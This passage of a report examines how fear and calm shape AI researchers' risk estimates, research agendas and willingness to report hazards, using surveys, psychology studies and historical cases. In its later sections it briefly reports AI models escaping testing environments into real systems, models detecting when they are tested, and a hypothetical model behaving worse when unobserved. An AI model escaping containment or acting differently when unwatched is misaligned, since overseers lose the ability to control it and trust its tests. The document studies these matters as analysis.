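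The large surveys also give little support to the idea that people paid by AI companies deny the danger. Industry and academic researchers both gave a median estimate of 5% in 2023, and Karanam reports that similar shares of each named existential risk as their main worry in 2024. But industry researchers were more likely to say that the public worries too much. "Industry" also includes many people who don't work at the leading companies, so researchers at those companies could still be more or less worried than academics.

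### Selection

Selection could explain why the safety leaders' estimates are so much higher than those of ordinary researchers. If researchers' log-odds roughly follow a bell curve centered on 5%, and one researcher in twenty gives more than 70%, as in the 2023 data, then about a fifth give 25% or more. If a conference chose its guests at random from everyone with an estimate above about 8%, their median estimate would be 25%, even if nobody had changed their mind or felt any particular emotion.

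Real invitations don't work like this, and the leaders answered a different question more than two years later. But the calculation shows that selection alone could produce the whole gap. The leaders also disagreed with each other, and half of them gave estimates below 14% or above 50%. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates, but the correlation between expected date and estimate was weak (−0.25).

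Selection can also affect which arguments people hear. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, argued in a 2023 essay that a small and intelligent community had worked hard to find arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, while no similar community had looked as hard for counterarguments. People who hear the results will tend to overestimate the danger even if they judge each argument well.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose there are eight good arguments on each side, and each alarming one doubles the odds of catastrophe while each reassuring one halves them. Someone who started at 1% and heard all sixteen would stay at 1%. If they heard only six alarming arguments and two reassuring ones, the odds would be multiplied by 16 and their estimate would rise to 14%. Fear could make people look for one kind of argument, but so could their job or ordinary curiosity.

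One reply is that the missing reassuring arguments may not exist, since AI companies and sceptical academics have had the money, knowledge and motive to find them. There is also some evidence that reassuring arguments are not scarce in public. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI, and found similar numbers of distinct causal arguments on the two sides of the extinction debate (38 and 32). But the count doesn't measure the arguments' strength, and people with high estimates may not hear both sides as often as podcast listeners do.

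### What the two sides argue about

Koçak and colleagues also compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction to find the basic disagreements behind each pair. About two-thirds of the disagreements were about causes or forecasts, such as whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. Only 11% were about values. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable but disagree about how gradually capable systems will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

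Koçak and colleagues analysed what people said and not why they believed it, so their findings don't rule out emotional influence. People whose reasoning is motivated still give reasons, so a frightened person, or someone who badly wanted AI to be safe, would also talk about causes and forecasts.

A more intensive project had a similar result. After the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for the reasons. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. This gap of 5.3 in log-odds hardly narrowed during the project. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about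 5% of the gap.

The two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered a longer period and more outcomes. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, a difference of only 0.4 in log-odds. If the groups disagreed simply because the sceptics felt comfortable about AI or the concerned group felt bad about it, we would expect a large gap here too. They seem to disagree mainly about how soon things could go badly wrong. Fear may still matter, since a danger to one's own children is more frightening than a danger to distant descendants, but a general feeling about AI can't be the whole explanation.

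The more worried forecasters were also about as accurate as the others on the tournament's short-term questions. This makes it less likely that fear impairs their judgement of AI in general, but it provides little evidence about their estimates of extinction risk.

Language models' estimates may not be free of human emotional bias. Kauk put the general 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates. In their explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect what people have already written. If fear or calm has biased human estimates, the models will have learned from those biased estimates.

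### How much could fear add?

Since nobody has measured the effect of fear on p(doom), the best we can do is borrow a figure from elsewhere. In the meta-analysis by Wake and colleagues, the average correlation between fear and judgements or choices about risk was 0.22. To turn a correlation r into a gap between two equally large groups, one fearful and one calm, we can use a standard formula:

d = 2r/√(1 − r²) = 0.44/0.976 ≈ 0.45

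Here d is the gap between the groups' averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual answers are spread. If the log-odds of AI researchers' estimates have a standard deviation of 1.5, the gap is 0.45 × 1.5, or about 0.68. Adding 0.68 to the log-odds of 5% gives about 9%. The same shift would raise the calm researcher's estimate in this report's opening example from 1% to 2%, still far below the frightened researcher's 10%.

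The result depends on how spread out the estimates are, which differs between the real groups. The table uses standard deviations calculated from the published ranges, assuming that log-odds follow a bell curve.

| Source of the spread | Standard deviation in log-odds | Fear would move 5% to |
|---|---|---|
| 59 safety leaders, 2026 | 1.4 | 9% |
| Assumed value | 1.5 | 9% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (upper half) | 2.3 | 13% |
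| AI specialists in the 2022 tournament | 3.0 | 17% |

An effect of this size would matter, because a government might treat a 13% chance of catastrophe differently from a 5% chance. But it can't explain the extremes of the debate. Moving a group from 5% to 90% would take a shift of 5.1 in log-odds. With a standard deviation of 1.5, that would require a correlation of about 0.86 between fear and the estimates, so fear would have to account for about three-quarters of the variation. LeCun's and Yudkowsky's estimates are more than 12 apart in log-odds, about nine times the largest shift in the table.

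Using a different correlation changes the result only modestly. Wake and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 for likelihood estimates alone, which would raise a 5% estimate to 8% with the assumed spread. They found 0.33 for people with anxiety disorders, which would raise it to 13%. If we instead compared very frightened people with very calm ones, two standard deviations above and below average fearfulness, the original correlation of 0.22 would give a gap of 1.3 in log-odds, enough to raise 5% to about 16%.

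These are rough estimates of a typical effect, and the true effect could be larger. The borrowed correlation comes from fear unrelated to the decision, and Ferrer and Ellis's results suggest that fear of AI itself may have a larger effect. Researchers may also be afraid for years, and over that time the fear could influence what they read and whom they talk to, which could raise their probability estimates further. The effect could also vary between researchers, and be close to zero for most and very large for a few.

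The effect could also be smaller than the calculation suggests. Many of the studies behind the 0.22 correlation only measured how anxious people were, so some of it may come from people feeling afraid because they already believed the risk was high. AI researchers also have technical knowledge that most participants in those studies lacked. Dread can also lead people to deny a danger, and if it raises some researchers' estimates and lowers others', the average shift will hide both effects.

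After the attacks of 11 September 2001, women estimated the risk of terrorism to be higher than men did, and differences in emotion explained most of the gap. A similar pattern among AI researchers might have indicated fear, but it did not appear in the 2023 survey, where women tended to expect less extreme outcomes than men, both good and bad. This is a weak test because only about one respondent in ten was a woman and nobody measured emotions.

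### A study that could settle more of it

A future survey could measure the effect of emotion by adding a short writing task. The organisers would randomly assign some researchers to write for a few minutes about a personal worry unrelated to AI, and others about a peaceful memory, before everyone answered the same extinction question. Any difference between the groups' estimates would be a bias, because neither topic provides information about AI. Respondents would rate their feelings only at the end, since asking about fear first might change their estimates.

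The 2023 survey was large enough to detect a shift in estimates from 5% to about 7%, assuming about 660 people in each group and the spread of answers found that year. The organisers would need to offer answers such as "less than 1 in 10,000", because at least one researcher in twenty answered 0% in 2023, and 0% has no finite log-odds.

A brief worry about something else is a poor substitute for years of fear about AI, so the study would also have to follow people over time. It could recruit students before they choose whether to work at a company, a university or a safety organisation, then ask them every six months about their fear of AI, their general anxiety, what they had read and their p(doom). Among people who had read similar things, whether fear or p(doom) rose first would help show which was causing the other.

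The same people could forecast events due within a year, such as benchmark results or security incidents involving AI. Scoring these forecasts would show whether people forecast better in months when they were frightened or calm. Comparing each person's forecasts across months would remove most of the effect of selection, which no existing survey of p(doom) has done.

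## How feelings steer the choice of what to study

Two researchers who give the same p(doom) may still spend their careers on different problems. One might study how AI systems deceive their testers, and the other how people come to rely too much on chatbots. Feelings could influence that choice by making some hazards seem more worthy of attention. They could also make one problem feel so urgent that researchers set others aside. And they could affect who stays in a field long enough to shape its research.

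Even when researchers are right to be alarmed about a hazard, the choice to study it should also depend on whether research could reduce the danger and how many people are already working on it.

### What experts worry about and what they rate as severe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 risks from AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Every expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most, which could be outside their specialism.

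Three risks ranked in the top five for both concern and severity: weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous AI capabilities, and the concentration of power. The biggest mismatch that Saeri and colleagues discuss is overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it, which ranked 8th for concern but 20th for severity. They suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may stand out especially to that expert, or that experts care about harms that the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

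Neither explanation requires emotion. A cybersecurity specialist who has never read a study of overreliance may still have watched colleagues accept a chatbot's wrong answers, so the problem comes to mind easily. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democratic norms, but had no category for losing skills or becoming dependent on a machine. Someone with good reason to worry about those harms would have had nowhere to record them.

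The two rankings also came from different groups of experts. All the experts could name any risk as a concern, but only those with relevant knowledge, between 34 and 163 people per risk, rated its severity. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. The average severity of the top five risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. If the other risks were as close together, a small change in one risk's average could move it several places.

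Dread or anxiety may still have contributed, but nobody measured how the experts felt. Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask how easily anyone could reduce each risk, so neither list is a ranking of what researchers should study. Researchers could test the effect of dread directly by asking the same people to rate each risk for severity, dread and how much research could help, and then tracking which problems those people work on over the next few years.

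Critics make a similar charge about the field's funding. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (AlgorithmWatch, 2025) argues that treating superintelligence as destiny makes it seem more urgent than questions such as democratic governance. It cites as evidence the $336 million that the charitable funder Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. That figure doesn't show that fear drove the choice or that the money would otherwise have gone to research on democracy. A calm funder who thought the danger was large and neglected might have spent the same amount.

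### Anxiety and the search for new options

In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that emotional arousal narrows people's attention. A frightened researcher might then concentrate on one hazard and miss others. But anxiety could also make people search more widely, because anxious people tend to dislike uncertainty and trying unfamiliar options can reduce it.

Psychologists study this search with simple games. In a typical one, people repeatedly choose whether to stay with a slot machine that pays fairly well or explore another that might pay better. Lloyd, Roiser and colleagues (2024), in *Reviewing explore/exploit decision-making as a transdiagnostic target for psychosis, depression, and anxiety*, had predicted that anxious people would explore more. In three of the six relevant studies they found, more anxious people did explore more, but in the other three they explored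 less, and the result seemed to depend on the game.

The effect of anxiety on exploration may also depend on whether the anxiety is lasting or temporary. In *Directed exploration is elevated in affective disorders*, people with high levels of anxiety and depression at first explored more than healthy people, apparently to learn about options they were unsure of. When the experimenters induced bodily feelings of anxiety, this group explored less, while the healthy group didn't change. Lasting and temporary anxiety might therefore have opposite effects on a researcher's curiosity.

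The timing of anxiety may also matter. In the study *Alterations in the amplitude and burst rate of beta oscillations*, three groups of 20 people tried out different rhythms on a keyboard and then learned which rhythms scored well. People who were anxious while trying things out varied their playing less and later scored lower than the control group, while those who were anxious at another stage scored about as well as the controls. But threats don't always reduce exploration. In a small experiment described in *Parsing the Role of the Hippocampus in Approach–Avoidance Conflict*, the prospect of a loss made 20 people more reluctant to accept a gamble, but they gathered information about as often as before.

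Different good moods seem to have different effects. In a 2008 meta-analysis, Baas, De Dreu and Nijstad found that people in good moods were slightly more creative than people in neutral ones. The benefit came mainly from lively moods such as happiness, and less from relaxed ones. Creativity is related to exploration but isn't the same thing. Also in 2008, Gable and Harmon-Jones reported that strongly wanting something, such as a dessert shown on film, narrowed people's attention. If these findings carry over to research, excitement about a promising result could make a scientist overlook alternatives, and calm might not make anyone more inventive.

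Choosing a research programme is very different from playing these games, in which players pick from a few options and usually see the result within seconds. A researcher may think about the choice for months, needs a supervisor or funder to agree, and may not know for ten years whether it was a good one. Exploring more isn't always better, since someone who changes topic every year may never finish anything. The experiments suggest that anxiety can affect the search for new problems, but we can't use them to predict whether it would narrow or widen a particular researcher's agenda.

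### Fear of a German atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, is a case in which fear changed what scientists worked on. According to IEER's *Always the Target*, scientists who had fled Europe joined above all to build the bomb before Germany did. The chemist Glenn Seaborg told the Academy of Achievement that it was a "most terrifying period", when the scientists thought they were losing the race with Hitler.

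This urgency drew scientists away from other research. In a recollection published by the Nuclear Museum, Richard Feynman described how physicists at Princeton stopped their own research and stripped their laboratories of equipment to build a device for separating uranium isotopes. He also put his own work aside, though he later took six weeks off from the project to finish his thesis.

The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable but mistaken. British scientists had calculated that a bomb was feasible and assumed German scientists had reached the same conclusion. In Times Higher Education's *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads*, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat explained that the German project had effectively ended by 1942, before the Manhattan Project started in earnest.

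Rotblat learned towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Rotblat Account*, published in 1985, gives his reasons and discusses why other scientists who had joined the project because they feared Germany didn't leave. Most often, he heard that they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought that these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

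Robert Wilson headed a research division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He gave a more detailed account in 1982 (the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*). In early 1945 he called a meeting to ask why they were still building a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. About 20 people came. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had advised him not to hold it, but attended and dominated the discussion. He pointed out that governments would soon meet to set up the United Nations. The group worried that the army would keep the bomb secret if nobody demonstrated it, and that countries would plan the peace without knowing it existed. They agreed to carry on.

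Wilson called this conclusion a "rationalization". In a remark quoted in Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019), he said he would like to think he would have walked away when Germany was defeated. His story fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning. But an argument can be sound even if people find it after deciding what they want to do. Wilson was also looking back after nearly four decades, and by then he had come to regret the bomb.

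Byers (2002) describes how many Manhattan Project scientists stopped worrying about a German bomb and began to worry about a nuclear arms race after the war. At Los Alamos, concern about the post-war world became a reason to finish the weapon, while in Chicago similar concern led to a call for restraint. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, wrote that Germany's defeat had averted the danger of an atomic attack, and warned of a future in which rival powers held such weapons without any control. He and his fellow signatories asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender on terms made public in detail.

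### Doubts about Rotblat's story

Rotblat's departure may not have been entirely about conscience. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the project partly pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship, and his wife was trapped in Poland. James Chadwick, the head of the British team at Los Alamos, was in a diplomatic dispute over foreign scientists and had reason to simplify matters by removing anyone who wasn't British. Rotblat had cautioned that his account left out personal matters, which might still be important.

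Rotblat also described his shock in March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Yet he stayed for about eight more months. In emails to the physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who described them in The New York Review of Books, Rotblat said that the news about Germany finally made him leave. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive*, a 2013 article, reports that his papers contradict some other parts of his account.

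Many of those who stayed may also have still been afraid. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, the historian Stan Norris says that Groves tried to limit news about Germany to keep the scientists working. Wilson recalled that his colleagues did not understand how little the Germans had achieved until the end of the war. Germany surrendered in May 1945 and the first test of the bomb was in July, so they had about ten weeks to reconsider. The case is good evidence that fear can start a research programme, but weaker evidence that scientists carry on for long after they know the fear is groundless.

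Strong fear doesn't necessarily drive people out of a field either. Chadwick led the British team even though he had begun taking sleeping pills in 1941, when he realised that a nuclear bomb was inevitable. In an interview 28 years later, which the physicist B. Cameron Reed quotes, he said he didn't think he had gone a night without them since.

After the war, Wilson refused to work on secret weapons projects, and Rotblat moved into medical physics. If other troubled scientists did the same, the people left to choose the next projects would have been more comfortable with weapons work, even if nobody's feelings had changed. Rotblat's break was gradual, however. Brown notes that for some years Rotblat kept teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme.

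### Whether fear of AI helped to start the AI race

Some people think fear of AI has had the same effect as fear of a German bomb. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that people who feared superintelligent AI inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading laboratories by spreading the belief that it was achievable and extremely powerful. A reader on LessWrong objected that there was no single "doomer" movement. The objection matters because the people who warned about AI and the people who founded companies may have had different feelings as well as different plans.

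Richard Ngo makes a more detailed case in *What just happened?*, which draws partly on his own time at DeepMind and OpenAI. He uses the word "pessimization" for people's tendency to bring about the opposite of their stated goals. His main example is researchers who wanted to make AI safe and ended up making it more powerful:

- At OpenAI, Dario Amodei led the effort to build GPT-3, a much larger language model than its predecessors, partly on the grounds that safety research needed stronger models.
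- Safety researchers there helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.
- Some of them joined a project called WebGPT because they thought that a model that could look things up would be more honest. It became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into the field.
- Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he urged his new colleagues to take language models seriously and helped to start work on their first large one.

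One reply is that these people were following a strategy and their feelings had little to do with it. Besides needing strong models to study, they wanted to stay ahead of China, and some thought language models were safer than systems that learn mainly by trial and error. They also worried about an "overhang", in which computing power piles up while AI research stands still. A later breakthrough could then use all of it at once, and AI might improve dangerously fast. They thought steady progress would make the later change more gradual.

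Ngo thinks the overhang argument was too convenient. People used it to defend speeding up algorithms, investment or public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit progress. He also points out that the rivals these researchers feared were often other researchers who worried about safety and made the same argument. Unlike the Manhattan Project's scientists, who were racing a programme that had already stopped, the AI researchers had real rivals, partly because each group gave the others a reason to hurry.

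Ngo puts less weight on fear of AI than on the wish to have a large impact, the attraction of money and prestige, and a reluctance to criticise powerful people. He says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also found that he had once voted down a post criticising AI companies, probably because he was afraid the safety community would alienate OpenAI. His testimony is better evidence that feelings influenced the research agenda than that fear of AI created the companies.

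Strategy and emotion can also work together. A founder might be frightened of AI and still reason correctly that a careful company should be among the leaders in developing it. One way to tell whether a stated reason motivates someone is to see whether they change course when it no longer applies. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon after he learned that there was no German bomb. Ngo gives Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a counterexample. Altman argued that faster progress would reduce the overhang of computing power, but Ngo later heard that he planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supply of computing power.

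People also disagree about how much difference the safety researchers made. Paul Christiano, who worked on human feedback at OpenAI, thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect without human feedback. Ngo replies that in OpenAI's tests, people preferred answers from a model trained with human feedback to answers from a model more than 100 times larger trained without it. But other companies might soon have developed the method themselves. Ngo also isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

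### Whether calm leads to easier problems

Calm could distort a research agenda too. A researcher who feels that things will probably be fine may choose problems that matter only if the danger is manageable, such as correcting the faults of current systems. If much more capable systems fail in different ways, this work may be of little use, even though each project looked successful.

Christiano's early work is a useful test of this argument. He proposed that researchers prepare for "prosaic" AI, human-level AI built without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, and argued that they could start at once with existing methods. Critics thought such systems probably couldn't be made safe. He also proposed combining many AI systems that imitate people, hoping the combination would be more capable but still safe. Ngo agrees with Yudkowsky that this approach hides the hard part of the problem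 in how the systems interact.

Christiano predicted that AI would improve more gradually than Yudkowsky expected, and Ngo thinks Christiano has been proved right. Christiano's choice of problem may have come from that forecast rather than from feeling comfortable. Nobody measured how calm he or his critics were, and no study has tested whether calmer AI researchers choose easier problems.

Someone who expects the worst may also have good reason to work on the manageable case. Suppose one research programme would do 10 units of good if the danger is manageable and none if it isn't, while another would do 1 unit of good only if the danger is very hard to manage. If m is the probability that the danger is manageable, the first programme is the better choice when:

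10m > 1 − m

This holds whenever m is above 1/11, or about 9%, so a researcher who thinks the danger has only a 30% chance of being manageable should still choose the first programme.

The answer can change as more people join the first programme. If it is so crowded that another researcher would add only 1 unit of good, the condition becomes m > 1 − m, so the first programme is better only if m is above 50%. The same researcher should now choose the harder problem. If they stay with the easier one because it is more pleasant to think about, calm has distorted their choice without changing their estimate of the danger.

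## Who reports a hazard, and what fear and calm do to the decision

A researcher who finds something worrying still has to decide whether to tell anyone. Suppose a tester notices that a new AI model behaves worse when it seems to detect that nobody is watching. Fear of what the model might do gives her a reason to report it, but she may also have a reason to keep quiet if she fears what her manager, her colleagues or the company's lawyers might do. We can't predict what she will do just from knowing that she is afraid.

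### When a report is worth making

A simple threshold keeps the two fears apart. Let q be the probability, in her view, that the hazard is real, B the benefit of a true warning, and F the cost of a false alarm. R is the personal cost of speaking, which she pays whether she is right or wrong. Compared with staying silent, she can expect a report to be worth qB − (1 − q)F − R. This is positive when:

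q > (R + F)/(B + F)

The table gives the threshold when B = 10 and F = 1. The units are arbitrary, and all the quantities reflect how she values them.

| Personal cost of speaking (R) | She reports if q is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 10 | 100% (she never reports) |

A tester who loses nothing by speaking up should report even a hazard that is probably not real, because a missed warning is much worse than a false alarm. She would then report a hazard she thought had a 10% chance of being real, while a calmer colleague who put the chance at 1% would not. If reporting carried a personal loss of only 1, both would stay silent.

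Fear of the hazard can raise q, or it can raise B by making the harm seem worse. With R at 4, doubling B to 20 lowers the threshold from 45% to 24%. But dread can also lead people to deny a danger, which lowers q and makes a report less likely. Fear of the consequences of reporting raises R. Calm can also work in either direction. Someone relaxed about the hazard sees less reason to report it, but being relaxed about an argument with the boss makes speaking easier.

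Telling a manager privately usually has smaller downsides than warning the public, but may also achieve less. If B is 5 and both F and R are 0.2, the threshold is only 8%. We should therefore expect people to report a hazard internally first and go public only if they are more confident or nobody listens.

Other witnesses also matter. If there is a probability s that someone else will report anyway, her own report makes a difference only in the remaining cases, and the threshold becomes:

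q > (R/(1 − s) + F)/(B + F)

With R = 1 and s = 0.75, the threshold is 45%, the same as if she were alone and the downside of speaking were four times as large. If everyone reasons like this, a hazard that any one of them would have reported alone may go unreported.

### The smoke-filled room

In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley tested the effect of having other people present. While students filled in a questionnaire, the experimenters blew what looked like smoke into the room through a vent and waited up to six minutes to see whether anyone would go out and report it.

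| Who was in the room | Smoke reported |
|---|---|
| One student alone | By 75% of students |
| One student and two calm actors | By 1 student in 10 |
| Three students | In 3 groups out of 8 |

Someone reported the smoke in 38% of the groups of three students. If each student had been as likely to report it as a student alone, and had decided independently, the figure would have been about 98%. Nine of the ten students who sat with actors stayed for the full six minutes. Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* describes how the actors glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went back to their forms, and said "I dunno" if a student asked about it.

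The actors looked indifferent, so the experiment doesn't show what effect equanimity would have. A colleague with equanimity might have calmly said that it looked like smoke and somebody should tell the staff.

It is also unclear whether being with other people made the students less willing to speak (raising R) or less convinced that there was a fire (lowering q). The students' own explanations suggest it lowered q. Those who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't from a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Almost all of them said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. But people who are embarrassed to look frightened may also persuade themselves that nothing is wrong, so the students' explanations don't rule out that they were afraid of looking foolish.

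### Grace's critique

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI. He argued that people who privately worry about AI try to look calm, see everyone else looking calm, and conclude that there is no emergency. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave a building, but he thought no event would make it socially acceptable to act on worries about AI before it was too late.

Katja Grace (2021), who later led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, agreed that people often hide their concern in front of others but disputed much of the rest. She argued that even fire alarms don't reliably get people to act. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even after a smoke alarm went off. People have also acted on climate change, the ozone hole and genetic engineering without any single event that made it acceptable to be concerned. In her account,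 someone mentions a worry lightly, others respond, and the group becomes more or less concerned as it learns more.

She also questioned whether the groups in the experiment were biased. Three people together have more information than one, so if two others look at the smoke and seem unworried, it may be reasonable to worry less. Perhaps people are too jumpy when alone, and being with others corrects this. The groups look foolish partly because the experimenters designed the smoke to look dangerous, and nobody was in danger.

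Grace also doubted that shame about being afraid was the main thing holding people back, and thought a general reluctance to stand out explained more. In an earlier experiment by Darley and Latané, people heard someone having what sounded like a seizure in another room. They were less likely to help if they thought others could hear it too, even though the others couldn't see what they did. Embarrassment doesn't easily explain this, though the chance that someone else would act might. Grace also listed many things that are hard to do in front of a group but don't involve fear, such as wearing a cape or being the first to dance, and called people who are held back in this way "groupstruck".

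The two explanations lead to different predictions about someone who leaves the room saying, "I'm just an unreasonably cautious person." If leaving is hard because people are ashamed of their fear, leaving with this remark should be harder than leaving silently. If it is hard because leaving seems to tell everyone else to follow, the remark should make it easier. Grace's intuition was that it would be easier, but she hadn't tested it.

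Her critique weakens the analogy with AI, but the concern remains because she still guessed that social pressure against showing fear was somewhat stronger overall than pressure to show it. The analogy is also limited because AI researchers have years to discuss the danger, while the students had six minutes. In groups that admire alarm, researchers may instead feel pressure to show fear.

### Why better teams reported more errors

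In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, looked at drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors, but they had higher recorded error rates. She suspected that their staff were simply more willing to talk about mistakes. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor her theory then visited the units and ranked them by how openly people spoke. The more open units tended to have more recorded errors.

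The number of error reports depends on how many errors people make and what share they report. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors and reports 80% of them, while another makes 30 and reports 30%. The first will have 16 reports and the second 9, so the safer unit will look more dangerous.

Eight units is a small sample, and some may have had sicker patients who needed more drugs. Edmondson's larger study, from 1999, covered 51 teams at a manufacturing company. She used the term "psychological safety" for a team's shared belief that its members can take social risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking for help. Teams with more psychological safety were more likely to discuss errors and seek feedback. The study measured attitudes and behaviour at the same time, so it can't prove that the psychological safety came before the behaviour.

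Psychological safety lowers R, which is different from feeling safe from the hazard, which lowers q. Staff at an AI company may feel free to object but raise few concerns because they all think the models are harmless. At another company, everyone may be frightened of the models but stay quiet because they fear the boss more.

In 2009, Jennifer Kish-Gephart and colleagues, including Edmondson, reviewed research on fear and silence at work and argued that fear can silence people in several ways. If a senior manager suddenly asks a meeting for objections, a frightened employee may stay silent without stopping to think. Someone with a week to decide may weigh the risks and deliberately keep quiet. After enough such occasions, silence can become a habit, and the person no longer notices that there is a decision to make.

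The threshold applies only to deliberate silence. Even if a company protected its staff well enough to bring R close to zero, those who had learned to stay silent out of habit might still not speak. The review is theoretical and draws on several fields, so it explains how fear might produce silence but doesn't measure how often it does.

### How warning signs become normal

People may also fail to report a hazard because they have stopped seeing it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process in her 1996 book on the Challenger accident. Engineers were surprised when they first found damage to the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets. They analysed it, concluded that the seals had enough safety margin, and accepted the risk. The next time they found similar damage, it was familiar. Each decision to fly became a precedent for accepting slightly more damage on a later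 flight.

Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". In her account, people mostly followed the rules, and their deadlines and budgets had already shaped what seemed reasonable to them. She rejected the idea that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. If she is right, protecting whistleblowers would not have helped much in those earlier years, because few people thought they had anything to reveal.

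By the night before Challenger's launch, some engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, feared that cold would stiffen the seals, and they recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete, since seals had also been damaged on a warm day. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Vaughan pointed out that engineers were expected to support their arguments with numbers, but their strongest argument was a judgement they couldn't fully quantify.

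So some of the people who saw the danger reported it, but without success. This also affects the threshold, because B depends on whether anyone will act on a warning. If managers ignore half of all true warnings, B falls from 10 to 5, and with R = 1 the threshold rises from 18% to 33%. Employees who have watched colleagues lose an argument like this may need to be much surer before they report a hazard.

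Near misses can speed up normalisation. In experiments published by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley in 2008, people rated a manager whose space mission had narrowly avoided disaster through luck much the same as one whose mission had simply succeeded. In another task, people who learned of earlier near misses were more willing than others to take a risk with a Mars rover. Later work by Dillon, Tinsley and others found that people became less cautious when a near miss was described as an escape from harm, and more cautious when the description showed how close the harm had come.

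A near miss is evidence about a system's safety both because an incident happened and because it ended well. Suppose an incident of a certain kind has a 20% chance of ending in disaster if the system is dangerous, and a 1% chance if it is fairly safe. A good ending then multiplies the odds that the system is dangerous by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. But if such incidents are five times as common in dangerous systems, the fact that one happened multiplies those odds by 5. Together, the two facts multiply the odds by about 4. Someone who notices only the good ending will lower their estimate of the danger when they should raise it.

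In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems, which may count as a near miss. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards, which suggests that the near miss didn't reassure them. As with the hospital units, the announcements don't show that these companies' models were more dangerous than those of companies that announced nothing.

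Some warnings seem to have become routine. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that models' awareness of being tested used to be science fiction and was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". But researchers can get used to a fact without accepting it. They may discuss this one every day because they are trying to fix it, and it clearly still worried Coxon.

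### Money and silence in 2024

*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a government-commissioned report in which workers at leading AI companies privately expressed significant worries about the safety of their work.

Speaking publicly about a hazard could cost a researcher a lot of money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity because he refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from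 raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

Such an agreement raises R for everyone who leaves, whether or not they have anything to report. It can also affect people who would never have gone to the press but are unsure what they are allowed to say to a regulator or a friend at another company.

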